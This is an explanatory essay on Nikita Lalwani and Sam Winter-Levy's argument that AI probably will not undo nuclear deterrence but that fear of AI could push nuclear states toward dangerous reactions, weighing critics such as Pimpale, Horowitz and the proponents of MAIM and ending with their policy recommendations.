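# Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy's policy recommendations on AI and nuclear stability

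## The argument behind the recommendations

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy are policy researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. They argue that artificial intelligence will probably not destroy nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear punishment, but that fear of AI could still lead nuclear-armed states to make dangerous choices. They therefore advise governments, mainly that of the United States, to have AI experts work alongside nuclear experts, check nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, talk carefully about an AI "race", and keep up arms control and crisis communication with rivals.

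Lalwani, a lawyer, was a director for technology on President Biden's National Security Council. Her work there dealt with semiconductors, AI and export controls, according to her Carnegie Endowment profile. She also advised the director of the CHIPS Program Office, the part of the Commerce Department that administers $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing. Winter-Levy, a senior fellow at Carnegie with a doctorate in politics from Princeton, studies the geopolitics of AI. Both rely on papers by nuclear specialists for technical detail on submarines, missile trucks and interceptors.

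Lalwani and Winter-Levy made their case in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, an essay that the magazine Foreign Affairs published on 7 August 2025. They later discussed it at length with Luisa Rodriguez, an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit whose podcast often covers risks from AI. Rodriguez recorded the conversation on 24 November 2025, and it came out on 10 March 2026.

### Why a second strike limits an AI leader

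Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own. As long as two rivals have it, attacking first is suicidal. The number of warheads matters less than how many are survivable, meaning likely to escape destruction in an enemy's first attack. To protect its weapons, the United States spreads them across silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that can move between hiding places, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

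Lalwani and Winter-Levy think this limits what any country leading in AI could impose. Their Foreign Affairs essay points out that the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington still struggles to get either government to do what it wants. Winter-Levy explained this using an idea from the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis. The outcome of a confrontation between nuclear powers depends on a "balance of nerves", meaning who cares more and will run the greater risk, and much less on who is richer or better armed. If a 15-fold economic advantage gives a country so little leverage, a larger one from AI may not give it much more. In a passage reprinted in Carnegie's *Proliferation News* (2025), the two call nuclear weapons "a major impediment to the bulldozing change brought by AI". They are arguing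 against the prediction, which they attribute to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that the most advanced AI could leave a state's rivals at its mercy.

The ceiling protects only what a state would plausibly risk nuclear war for, such as its territory or the survival of its government. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib made much the same argument a few months earlier in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) and were more explicit about this limit. American nuclear weapons did not keep Russia out of Ukraine. They wrote that a country that lost the AI race but kept its arsenal could defend its own territory but might still lose one proxy war after another. So even if Lalwani and Winter-Levy are right, an AI leader could still gain a great deal.

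### Three ways to undo a second strike

Lalwani named three ways in which AI might remove the ceiling. A state could find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could retaliate, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the rival's nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications, command posts and procedures that detect an attack and carry launch orders. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop the missiles its rival launched in retaliation.

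Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar is of little use underwater, so navies mostly listen for vessels designed to be silent, across tens of millions of square miles of ocean that shipping makes noisier over time. AI could combine weak signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar that might pick up a faint wake. Winter-Levy doubts that this would let a navy track every submarine continuously and at the same time. The navy being hunted can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

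AI is better suited to finding missile launchers carried on trucks. The United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers in public, so a recognition system would have plenty of training data. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search, and then bombard, perhaps by orders of magnitude. But a defending state can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster.

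Lalwani and Winter-Levy see cyberattack as the most plausible way to disrupt a rival's command and control, and also the hardest to assess. An attacker might locate the deepest bunkers, but some lie 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. Malware might blind early-warning systems or hold up launch orders, and even a delay would give an attacker more time to hunt submarines and trucks. But malware needs lasting access to the rival's network, and a rival who discovers it may take it for the start of a nuclear attack. States also keep separate backup networks that run different software, and some have prepared to retaliate without any word from the capital. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, and Moscow built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be gone.

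Missile defence has to track hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within about half an hour. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but only if it can learn from good data about decoys, which rivals can hide or falsify in their missile tests. Rivals can also add more decoys, which cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentioned a figure of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's arsenal but would not stop Russia's.

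### How sure an attacker would have to be

A splendid first strike has to work completely, and a small calculation shows how demanding that is. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from the authors. Suppose a state has 100 nuclear targets, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

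or about 37%. If the attacker improves to 99.9% per target, the chance of complete success rises to about 90%. For a 99% chance of complete success, it needs roughly 99.99% per target. And a single failure could be enough to ruin the attacker, since by Winter-Levy's account one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If they were correlated, complete success would be more likely, but failure would be much worse. Suppose all errors have one cause, such as a decoy that fools the attacker's AI either everywhere or nowhere. At the same 99% per target, the attacker would have a 99% chance of destroying all 100 weapons and a 1% chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is one in both versions, but with independent errors, more than five weapons would survive only about once in 1,900 attempts. Real errors would presumably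 fall somewhere between these two cases.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy emphasize testing because an attacker would want to know beforehand whether a strike would work. A navy can practise against its own submarines and learn roughly how often it finds one. But a country cannot rehearse against all of a rival's forces together, or try its malware on the real launch network, because the rival might mistake the test for the attack. Simulations are only as good as the attacker's knowledge of very secret systems. So practice can give an attacker a fair idea of its success rate against one target, but very little idea of whether everything would work at once. Lalwani asked her listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows with 100% certainty where all of China's weapons are, and to consider whether he would believe it enough to launch.

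Lalwani and Winter-Levy add that leaders may hold back even from an attack they expect to succeed, as American leaders did while the United States alone had the bomb. Winter-Levy also points out that technological dominance did not bring victory in Vietnam or over the Taliban. This precedent is less convincing, because those were long wars for control of a country and offer little evidence of how a government would respond to a nuclear threat it could no longer answer.

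### The objection from damage limitation

The calculation above treats one surviving submarine as total failure, but many American planners would not. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the US government has long had a policy of damage limitation, which means targeting an enemy's nuclear forces to reduce the harm they could do, even if some would survive. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two American cities and losing twenty. Most academics, he said, think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would mean little when the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States, and that trying to do it is itself destabilising. He does not take a side. He said that what counts as unacceptable damage is a political question, and that the answer will vary with the leaders and the stakes.

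Specialists had this argument over China a decade ago. Charles Glaser (2016), in *Forgoing U.S. Damage-Limitation against China's Nuclear Weapons*, advised Washington to give up damage limitation. He thought it would be meaningful only if it cut China's retaliation against American cities to somewhere between 10 medium-yield warheads and the equivalent of 40 one-megaton weapons, and that China could prevent this by hiding, using decoys and attacking satellites. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long (2017), in *The Limits of Damage Limitation*, replied that Glaser and his co-author Steve Fetter had committed the "fallacy of the last move", because when one side uses decoys, the other builds sensors that see through them. They also argued that the capability doesn't have to be reliable. In a crisis, it is enough for the weaker side to believe that its opponent is more willing to gamble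 because it has some chance of limiting the damage.

This is a serious problem for Lalwani and Winter-Levy, because Green and Long start from the same theorists, Schelling and Jervis. If resolve decides nuclear confrontations, then anything that strengthens one side's resolve matters, including the ability to launch a first strike that would only partly work. Rodriguez gave the example of an attack that cuts a 300-weapon retaliation to five. That requires a success rate of a little over 98%, which is far too low for a splendid first strike, one that eliminates the enemy's ability to retaliate. Yet if each of the five weapons carries one medium-yield warhead, the damage falls below even the strict end of Glaser's range. AI might make such a first strike possible long before it could guarantee a perfect one. Lalwani and Winter-Levy's case that deterrence will hold is therefore strong against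 the idea of a perfect disarming attack, but much weaker against the idea that partial success would change how hard states push each other.

### Windows of vulnerability

Lalwani and Winter-Levy acknowledge an exception to their argument. Winter-Levy says that if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt, a window of vulnerability opens, when one side's new capability has outrun the other side's ability to protect its forces. A "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, could open such a window, and so could ordinary progress if a rival's bureaucracy is slow enough. The Cold War offers a partial precedent. For stretches between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland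 and Britain. Moscow was slow to respond, but the US advantage never came close to allowing a splendid first strike.

Rivals will notice some advances more easily than others. Filling the ocean with sensors or building a vast missile defence is physical work that other states can see and start to counter. They can't see the United States improving the software it uses to read intelligence it already collects, so a rival might not learn that its trucks had become easy to find. This is awkward for Lalwani and Winter-Levy, because they think finding trucks is the task for which AI is best suited.

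Lalwani and Winter-Levy are somewhat reassured that armed forces absorb new technology slowly. Even after an overnight breakthrough, a state would have to test the technology, rewrite its doctrine and retrain people. But the threatened state has a bureaucracy too, and it may have heavier equipment to change. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Nets and dummy trucks are cheap and take far less time, so whether the threatened state could adapt in time depends largely on whether they would be enough.

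### Could AI make a first strike affordable?

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in June in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that disarming attacks have stayed out of reach because of their price, not because of physics. He reasons from the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out a weapon that the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI did most of the engineering, testing and paperwork that make military hardware expensive, the interceptor might cost only $100,000. A rival without such AI would still pay $1 million per missile, so the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could cut costs tenfold by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then afford satellites that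 spot submarines, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, puts the cost of 100,000 orbiting interceptors at about $20 billion. The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence. The estimate assumes that launch costs fall from about $1,600 per kilogram to $100, and that an interceptor costs $100,000, when a 1980s design would have cost around $1 million in today's money. Without those two assumptions, the cost is roughly $250 billion to $310 billion, which a superpower could still pay over several years.

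The bigger difficulty is how little defence the money buys. Only interceptors that are overhead can reach a missile as it climbs, so Pimpale estimates that stopping one missile requires 10,000 interceptors in orbit, and stopping ten from the same spot requires 100,000. Even at his optimistic prices, each extra missile in a salvo costs the AI leader about $2 billion, while the missile in his example costs $1 million. Submarines fire in salvos, and they are the weapons a first strike would be most likely to miss. Pimpale would add a layer of cheap ground-based interceptors, which helps, but by his figures the retaliating side still has the cost advantage when orbital defences face submarines.

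Lalwani and Winter-Levy's point about visibility applies here too, since nobody can put 100,000 interceptors into orbit unobserved. Pimpale responds that an attacker might disguise orbiting weapons as, say, data centres, so a rival could see the satellites but misread their purpose. Green and Long expected the opposite mistake, that China would suspect the worst whatever Washington intended, because sensors for hunting missiles look the same as sensors for other jobs. A build-up on Pimpale's scale seems unlikely to escape that suspicion.

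Pimpale concedes that rivals can build cheap countermeasures, such as tunnels and decoys, fairly quickly, and that keeping the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than defending against retaliation. He counts on the leader's better AI to counter each measure faster than the rival can think of new ones, and estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to develop a usable first strike. But he puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. A rival seven months behind would have the same cheap engineering long before the leader had finished building, so the scenario needs a much larger gap than today's. Pimpale expects that secrecy and AI's growing role in its own development could open one. Russia, which has almost no AI industry, looks more exposed than China.

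Pimpale's argument is strongest on surprise attacks. In peacetime, he notes, Russia and China keep their missile trucks in garrisons at known locations, and most states have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. Netting, decoys and fast driving protect trucks that are already on the road. An attacker who struck without warning would have only a handful of submarines to find and could hit the trucks in their garrisons. The rival's obvious response is to keep more trucks and submarines on patrol at all times, which is expensive and makes accidents more likely. Lalwani and Winter-Levy worry more about this kind of reaction than about the splendid first strike itself.

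## How fear of AI can destabilize nuclear rivals

A state that hides its missiles can only guess how well its rivals can find them. Lalwani and Winter-Levy's central warning is that a state may overestimate its rivals' abilities. If it believes a rival's AI can locate its missile trucks or get into its command network, it may try to protect its ability to retaliate in ways that make an arms race, an accident or an early launch more likely. Lalwani and Winter-Levy write in Foreign Affairs that states may see a greater threat and react dangerously even if predictions about AI turn out to be exaggerated.

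Such a belief is hard to correct. A state can't see its rival improving the software that reads satellite images, so it can't rule out a breakthrough. Washington could promise that its systems are no better than before, but it would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors check them. In *Against racing to AGI*, a paper about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest that the mere impression of such a capability could undermine deterrence. Nuclear states would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

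If China built more warheads because it feared American AI, planners in Washington might want a larger arsenal too, whatever China's motive. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note that the problem is worst when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike, as they do with warheads. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that such moves and countermoves are essentially a nuclear arms race, and that they are very expensive and create a great deal of hostility and distrust. He therefore worries about the same countermeasures that make him fairly confident in deterrence.

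### What frightened states might do

Lalwani and Winter-Levy discuss all the reactions below in their essay or interview. They describe the dangers mostly in general terms, as a higher risk of escalation or accidental launch, so the last column adds an explanation of how each danger could arise.

| Reaction | What it protects | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Build more warheads | Leaves more weapons after an attack of a given size | Rivals may build more too |
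| Put more missiles on mobile launchers | Moves weapons away from fixed sites that a rival can map | More nuclear weapons on the road, where accidents can happen |
| Drive the launchers faster | Widens the area an attacker has to search and bombard | More crashes |
| Send fewer radio signals | Gives a rival less to intercept | Headquarters may not reach a crew in time to correct a mistake |
| Hang netting and build decoys | Makes an attacker less sure of its targets | Rivals may count decoys as real launchers and build up in response |
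| Delegate launch authority to lower-ranking commanders | Allows retaliation when orders can't get through | More people could launch by mistake or without permission |
| Cut the number of steps before retaliation | Allows retaliation before an attack disables the command network | Less time and fewer checks to catch a false alarm |

Lalwani and Winter-Levy do not rank these reactions by danger, but some are much more dangerous than others. Putting a net over a road makes an attacker less certain of success without changing who can fire the missile. Delegating launch authority and shortening launch procedures protect retaliation by removing checks that would stop a mistaken launch. If a government acts on its fears, netting is safer for everyone than delegation or shorter procedures.

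A government may not have that choice, because netting doesn't protect against malware. If it fears for its command network, it can build more backup networks, but delegating launch authority is quicker. Fear of cyberattack therefore pushes states towards the most dangerous reactions, and it is also the fear that evidence is least able to settle, because cyberattack is so hard to assess. Delegation can also appeal to a state that worries only about its missile trucks, since a crew that can fire on its own authority needs fewer long-range messages that a rival could intercept.

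In a crisis, Lalwani says, a state could take the more aggressive option of attacking or impairing a rival's satellites and moving its own launchers while the rival couldn't see them. She calls this provocative and thinks it less likely in peacetime. If this affected satellites that warn of missile launches, the rival might think a nuclear attack had begun.

Faster driving is a good example of why a state would accept some extra danger. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an attacker spots a launcher and needs 30 minutes to hit it, roughly the flight time of a missile between the United States and Russia or China. A launcher free to move in any direction at 40 km/h could by then be anywhere within 20 km. At 80 km/h, it could be anywhere within 40 km. The areas are

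$$\pi \times 20^2 \approx 1{,}260 \text{ km}^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi \times 40^2 \approx 5{,}030 \text{ km}^2$$

so doubling the speed quadruples the area. Winter-Levy said that most unclassified studies assume the attacker would bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads. If one warhead destroyed any truck within 3 km (another assumption made only for the arithmetic), the attacker would need at least 45 warheads for the smaller circle and at least 178 for the larger one, all to destroy a single launcher. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, which reduces both numbers, and an attacker who could keep watching the truck would need far fewer. But the advantage of speed is large. The cost is that a truck at twice the speed hits an obstacle with four times the energy, and this truck is carrying a nuclear missile.

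Lalwani and Winter-Levy think all this is especially risky for India, Pakistan and other nuclear states that have less money and a shorter history of handling such weapons. They don't explain why, but one reason is that delegating launch authority safely takes reliable communications, locks that prevent unauthorised use and well-trained crews, all of which cost money. India and Pakistan are also neighbours, so a missile from one would reach the other within minutes, and both already have little time to decide how to respond. Neither would have to face a leading AI power to feel threatened. Pakistan, for example, would only have to believe that India had acquired tools good enough to find its launchers.

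### Trust in machines and confidence in retaliation

Whether armed forces would loosen their control depends partly on how much they trust new technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz (2026) describes how that trust tends to change. Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. He writes that people at first overestimate how well a technology works and stop looking for its errors, a habit called automation bias. Accidents and disappointments then lower their expectations while the technology keeps improving, until they trust it less than they should. With enough experience, their expectations come to match its performance.

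Horowitz considers the early period the most dangerous for nuclear stability. A military might rely on an algorithm to detect missile launches before the algorithm was good enough, or take chances in a crisis because it believed AI had given it better surveillance. Distrust can also do harm if officers ignore a system that has correctly recognised a false alarm.

Horowitz's evidence for this pattern comes from outside the nuclear field. In 2003, false confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to deadly friendly fire. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though repeating rifles were already a mature technology. Horowitz also cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick on people doing a monitoring task. Those with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those with no aid.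 They missed events the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully valid indicators.

Horowitz argues that the more confident nuclear states are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to adopt AI in dangerous ways. A state that trusts its submarines to survive gains little from an uncrewed weapon or a faster launch process that might fail. He notes that senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, and that the Air Force general in charge of bombers wanted a crew aboard the new B-21. Russia, which has weaker conventional forces and so relies more on nuclear weapons, has pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Horowitz expects vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting.

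This evidence is thin. Horowitz writes that it is hard to make a strong empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability, "or even a weak one", because states have barely begun to put AI into their nuclear systems. He adds that authoritarian leaders may like automation because they distrust their own soldiers, which is another possible explanation for the difference between the United States and Russia.

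If Horowitz is right, though, the danger Lalwani and Winter-Levy warn about is greater, because a state that feared a rival's AI would lose some confidence in its second strike and become readier to take risks with AI of its own. It would probably take those risks while people still overrated the technology, since overrating the rival's AI caused the fear. Horowitz adds that AI could produce similar reactions without threatening nuclear forces. If AI makes conventional war much faster, a government may fear losing before it has time to make a considered decision. It might then delegate launch authority or adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed.

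He also gives reasons to expect restraint. Leaders want to keep control over whether a war goes nuclear, and armed forces want systems that work, so both have reason to refuse a risky shortcut. Faster detection could even give a leader more time to think. These reasons are strongest in countries that already feel secure.

### Talking about a race

If fear causes so much of the damage, governments can help by not adding to it. Lalwani and Winter-Levy advise American officials to choose their words carefully when they talk about the need to race to advanced AI or about being first to develop what Lalwani called "a sort of wonder weapon". An official who promises Americans a decisive advantage over China is also telling Beijing that its nuclear deterrent may soon be worthless. Lalwani and Winter-Levy offer no model wording and don't single out any statement that went too far.

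The study by Abraham and colleagues helps to show how such talk could matter. In their model, two countries each decide whether to speed up their development of AGI at the expense of safety. The first to get there receives a payoff A and the other receives a payoff B. In a stripped-down version, each country has a one-half chance of being first if neither speeds up, and a country that speeds up alone raises its chance to p. Its expected gain is

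$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(A - B)$$

which it weighs against the added risk of a disaster. What counts is how large the two governments believe A to be. If officials keep describing AI as a decisive weapon, the perceived A goes up, and so does the temptation to race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, similarly warn that an all-out race driven by hopes of an overwhelming and lasting advantage would seriously endanger American security.

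American officials have often ignored this advice in their public language. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, likening AGI to the atomic bomb. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote it, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". A presidential order from the same year, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order: Launching the Genesis Mission*, places America in "a race for global technology dominance". Dominance could mean only selling the most chips and software, but a Chinese nuclear planner has no particular reason to read it that way. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a milder aim, though,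 in its account of a June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity: "maintaining American leadership".

On 29 September 2026, President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the US government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He had told the UN General Assembly about the plan a week earlier, so foreign governments were among the first to hear of it (Kitson 2026, *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*). The term normally refers to a hypothetical intelligence beyond human abilities, the kind of AI a rival would have most reason to fear.

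The order probably confuses rivals more than it frightens them. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that it left existing legal definitions unchanged, and Chinese analysts can see that Washington has renamed its software without improving it. But the new term also makes official statements less informative, because the government already calls an ordinary chatbot by the same name it would use if an American laboratory built something far beyond human ability. Trump sounded a little wary of the technology on 4 December, saying that "sometimes it might be too super" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

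One objection to worrying about rhetoric is that rivals judge capabilities. China can count data centres, chip purchases and missile interceptors, and it would be foolish to relax because American officials softened their language. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr writes that most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that experts there do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. If so, American talk of an AI race has not yet caused the panic that Lalwani and Winter-Levy fear.

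The objection is strong for things rivals can count and weaker for software, which they must judge mostly from statements and guesses. Even for software, boasting probably does more harm than reassurance does good, because a cautious military planner will believe a threat more readily than a promise. Careful language is still worthwhile because it has almost no downside and is compatible with acknowledging that countries are competing. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, in which no country gains power over all the others by finishing first.

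### Threatening sabotage instead

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would handle these fears very differently. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They propose that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, with methods ranging from covertly spoiling an AI system's training to physically attacking data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop an AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack.

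The best argument for MAIM is that states would be tempted to attack rivals' AI projects anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no major power would stand by while a rival built an AI that might overturn nuclear deterrence. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises to use it peacefully. They want to replace improvised attacks with known rules. States would discuss which activities they regard as intolerable, above all AI research with no human involvement, and would respond to them in gradual steps. The fear of sabotage would also give governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is practical because large data centres are hard to hide, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.

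Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a better argument against destroying a rival's AI industry than against slowing it with malware. His more serious criticism is that nobody would know when to act, because AI improves in many small steps and a government watching from outside would struggle to tell when a rival had crossed the line. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

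Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that deterrence can work without exact thresholds. Washington has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken the grid down. The first reply is partly fair, but under MAIM a government that overestimates its rival's AI may attack the rival's data centres, when it might otherwise have built decoys.

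Much of this disagreement depends on whether nuclear deterrence can survive advanced AI. If Lalwani and Winter-Levy are right that it probably can, a country losing the AI race has much less reason to risk war by attacking data centres in another nuclear state. But if a sudden breakthrough could disarm that country, it would still have the motive for sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, however carefully US officials spoke.

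Mazarr's proposal is closer to the restraint that Lalwani and Winter-Levy favour. He suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Because he doesn't expect either side to trust that promise, he also wants the United States to disperse and harden its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. This conflicts with MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

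## Preparing governments and protecting nuclear command systems

Governments can act on much of Lalwani and Winter-Levy's advice without a rival's cooperation. In Foreign Affairs, they ask American officials to hire more AI experts and include them alongside nuclear experts in policy-making. They also ask officials to watch for rapid gains in competitors' AI and review nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, especially in cyberspace. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that officials should also talk to the companies building the most capable AI models.

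She calls the joint policy-making and the reviews no-regrets moves because they are worth making whether AI progress is fast or slow. A flaw in an early-warning network is worth fixing even if AI stops improving, since a human hacker might also find it. She first suggested hiring experts as a response to a fast takeoff, but this too is worth doing if progress is slow. An official who understands AI can refute an exaggerated claim about a rival's abilities as well as confirm a true one.

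### Bringing AI and nuclear specialists together

Winter-Levy wants AI and nuclear experts to work together because AI experts know what is coming in their field but don't know nuclear deterrence, while nuclear experts often don't follow the latest AI. Judging whether a rival could find every missile truck requires both kinds of expertise. An AI specialist can estimate how often a recognition system would mistake a decoy for a launcher, and whether it would make the same mistake everywhere. A nuclear specialist knows how many surviving weapons would still deter an attack.

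The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, brought together more than 60 people from these fields in Washington in February 2026. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants described a "translation problem". Policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules for them, and developers don't know enough about nuclear operations to foresee how their systems might behave in a crisis. The federation suggests regular technical briefings, incident reports and joint exercises in which experts try to make a system fail.

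Some of this contact has begun outside government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, runs a training programme for mid-career national security professionals. In *Two Black Boxes*, Murphy describes the week its first group spent in the San Francisco Bay Area. But visits do not replace having experts present when officials make decisions. Contact with the companies also depends on good relations, and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over AI safeguards strained those relations in February 2026.

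Lalwani and Winter-Levy don't say which agencies should hire, how many people they need or what those people should be allowed to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) says agencies should be able to check claims about AI capabilities without relying entirely on AI companies' word.

### What monitoring would have to track

According to the Foreign Affairs essay, the full automation of AI research could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If AI systems did all the work of designing better AI systems, progress might be much faster than governments expect.

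AI systems already do some machine-learning research. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by 2025 a system from the company Sakana AI had independently produced a machine-learning paper that a workshop accepted. Producing one paper is much easier than running a whole research programme.

A simple calculation shows how different partial and full automation could be. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes faster by a factor of

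$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

The factor is about 1.33 when *s* is 25%, 10 when it is 90%, and 100 when it is 99%. Real research also needs computing time, which would reduce the larger factors, and AI may speed up the work that people still lead. But the calculation suggests that most of the acceleration would come as *s* approaches 100%, so a government that waited for research to become visibly faster might get little warning. The Federation of American Scientists recommends tracking the automation of research itself as one sign of where AI is heading.

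To spot a window of vulnerability, a government would have to track automation as well as how quickly armed forces put new models to use and how quickly their rivals change the way they protect their weapons. Lalwani and Winter-Levy do not list indicators or set a threshold for action.

The hardest part is monitoring a rival's progress. Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at Carnegie, wrote in a paper for the Washington roundtable that American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Analysts still disagreed about what the traces meant, and President Truman seems to have doubted for years that the Soviets had the bomb. An AI breakthrough would not leave even that kind of evidence. American officials can ask American companies how much of their research is done by AI, but for a Chinese laboratory they would have to rely on intelligence, published work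 and whatever the laboratory chose to reveal.

Nicholas Generous and two colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory suggest another way to learn what a rival might do. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, they propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science", where large numbers of AI agents would look for new military technologies and for ways around American defences. They argue that no theory can predict what 100,000 such agents would find, so the United States has to try it. This would probably give better warning than watching the rival from outside. But unlike hiring experts, it is not a no-regrets measure, because a rival could easily mistake the project for a search for a first-strike capability, and some of its discoveries could serve that purpose.

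### Looking for flaws in nuclear command and control

In peacetime, nuclear command and control keeps track of a country's own weapons, updates its war plans and gathers information about enemy forces. During an attack, it has to warn leaders, let them consult one another and carry their orders to crews, including those on submerged submarines. Lalwani said US nuclear command and control has more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, ground radars, nuclear explosion sensors, and fixed and mobile command posts. The US Air Force owns over 100 of these systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

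Having so many systems gives a country more than one way to receive a warning or send an order. Suppose, as an illustration, that an attacker has a 90% chance of blocking each of five independent routes for a launch order. Its chance of blocking all five is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

or about 59%. If all five routes depended on the same piece of software, however, a single flaw could block them together, and the attacker's chance would return to 90%. A review should therefore look especially hard for parts that supposedly separate systems share. Lalwani and Winter-Levy warn that the risk may grow as states replace old analogue equipment and wired connections with digital ones. The United States is in the middle of such a replacement, and some proposals would bring commercial systems into the new network.

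Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider cyberattack both the most plausible threat and the least certain one because so little can be known about hidden software flaws. Engineers can estimate whether a warhead would crush a bunker, but not how many undiscovered flaws a secret program contains, even if they wrote it. Winter-Levy thinks that such flaws almost certainly exist and that it is an open question whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. A cyberattack also doesn't require a fleet of sensors or interceptors that a rival could see being built.

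War games suggest that leaders might exploit such a flaw if they found one. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, government officials and academics. Many players who had a way into their opponent's nuclear command network used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. Real leaders would probably be more cautious, because players in a game risk nothing. Still, a government that found and fixed the flaw first would remove the temptation.

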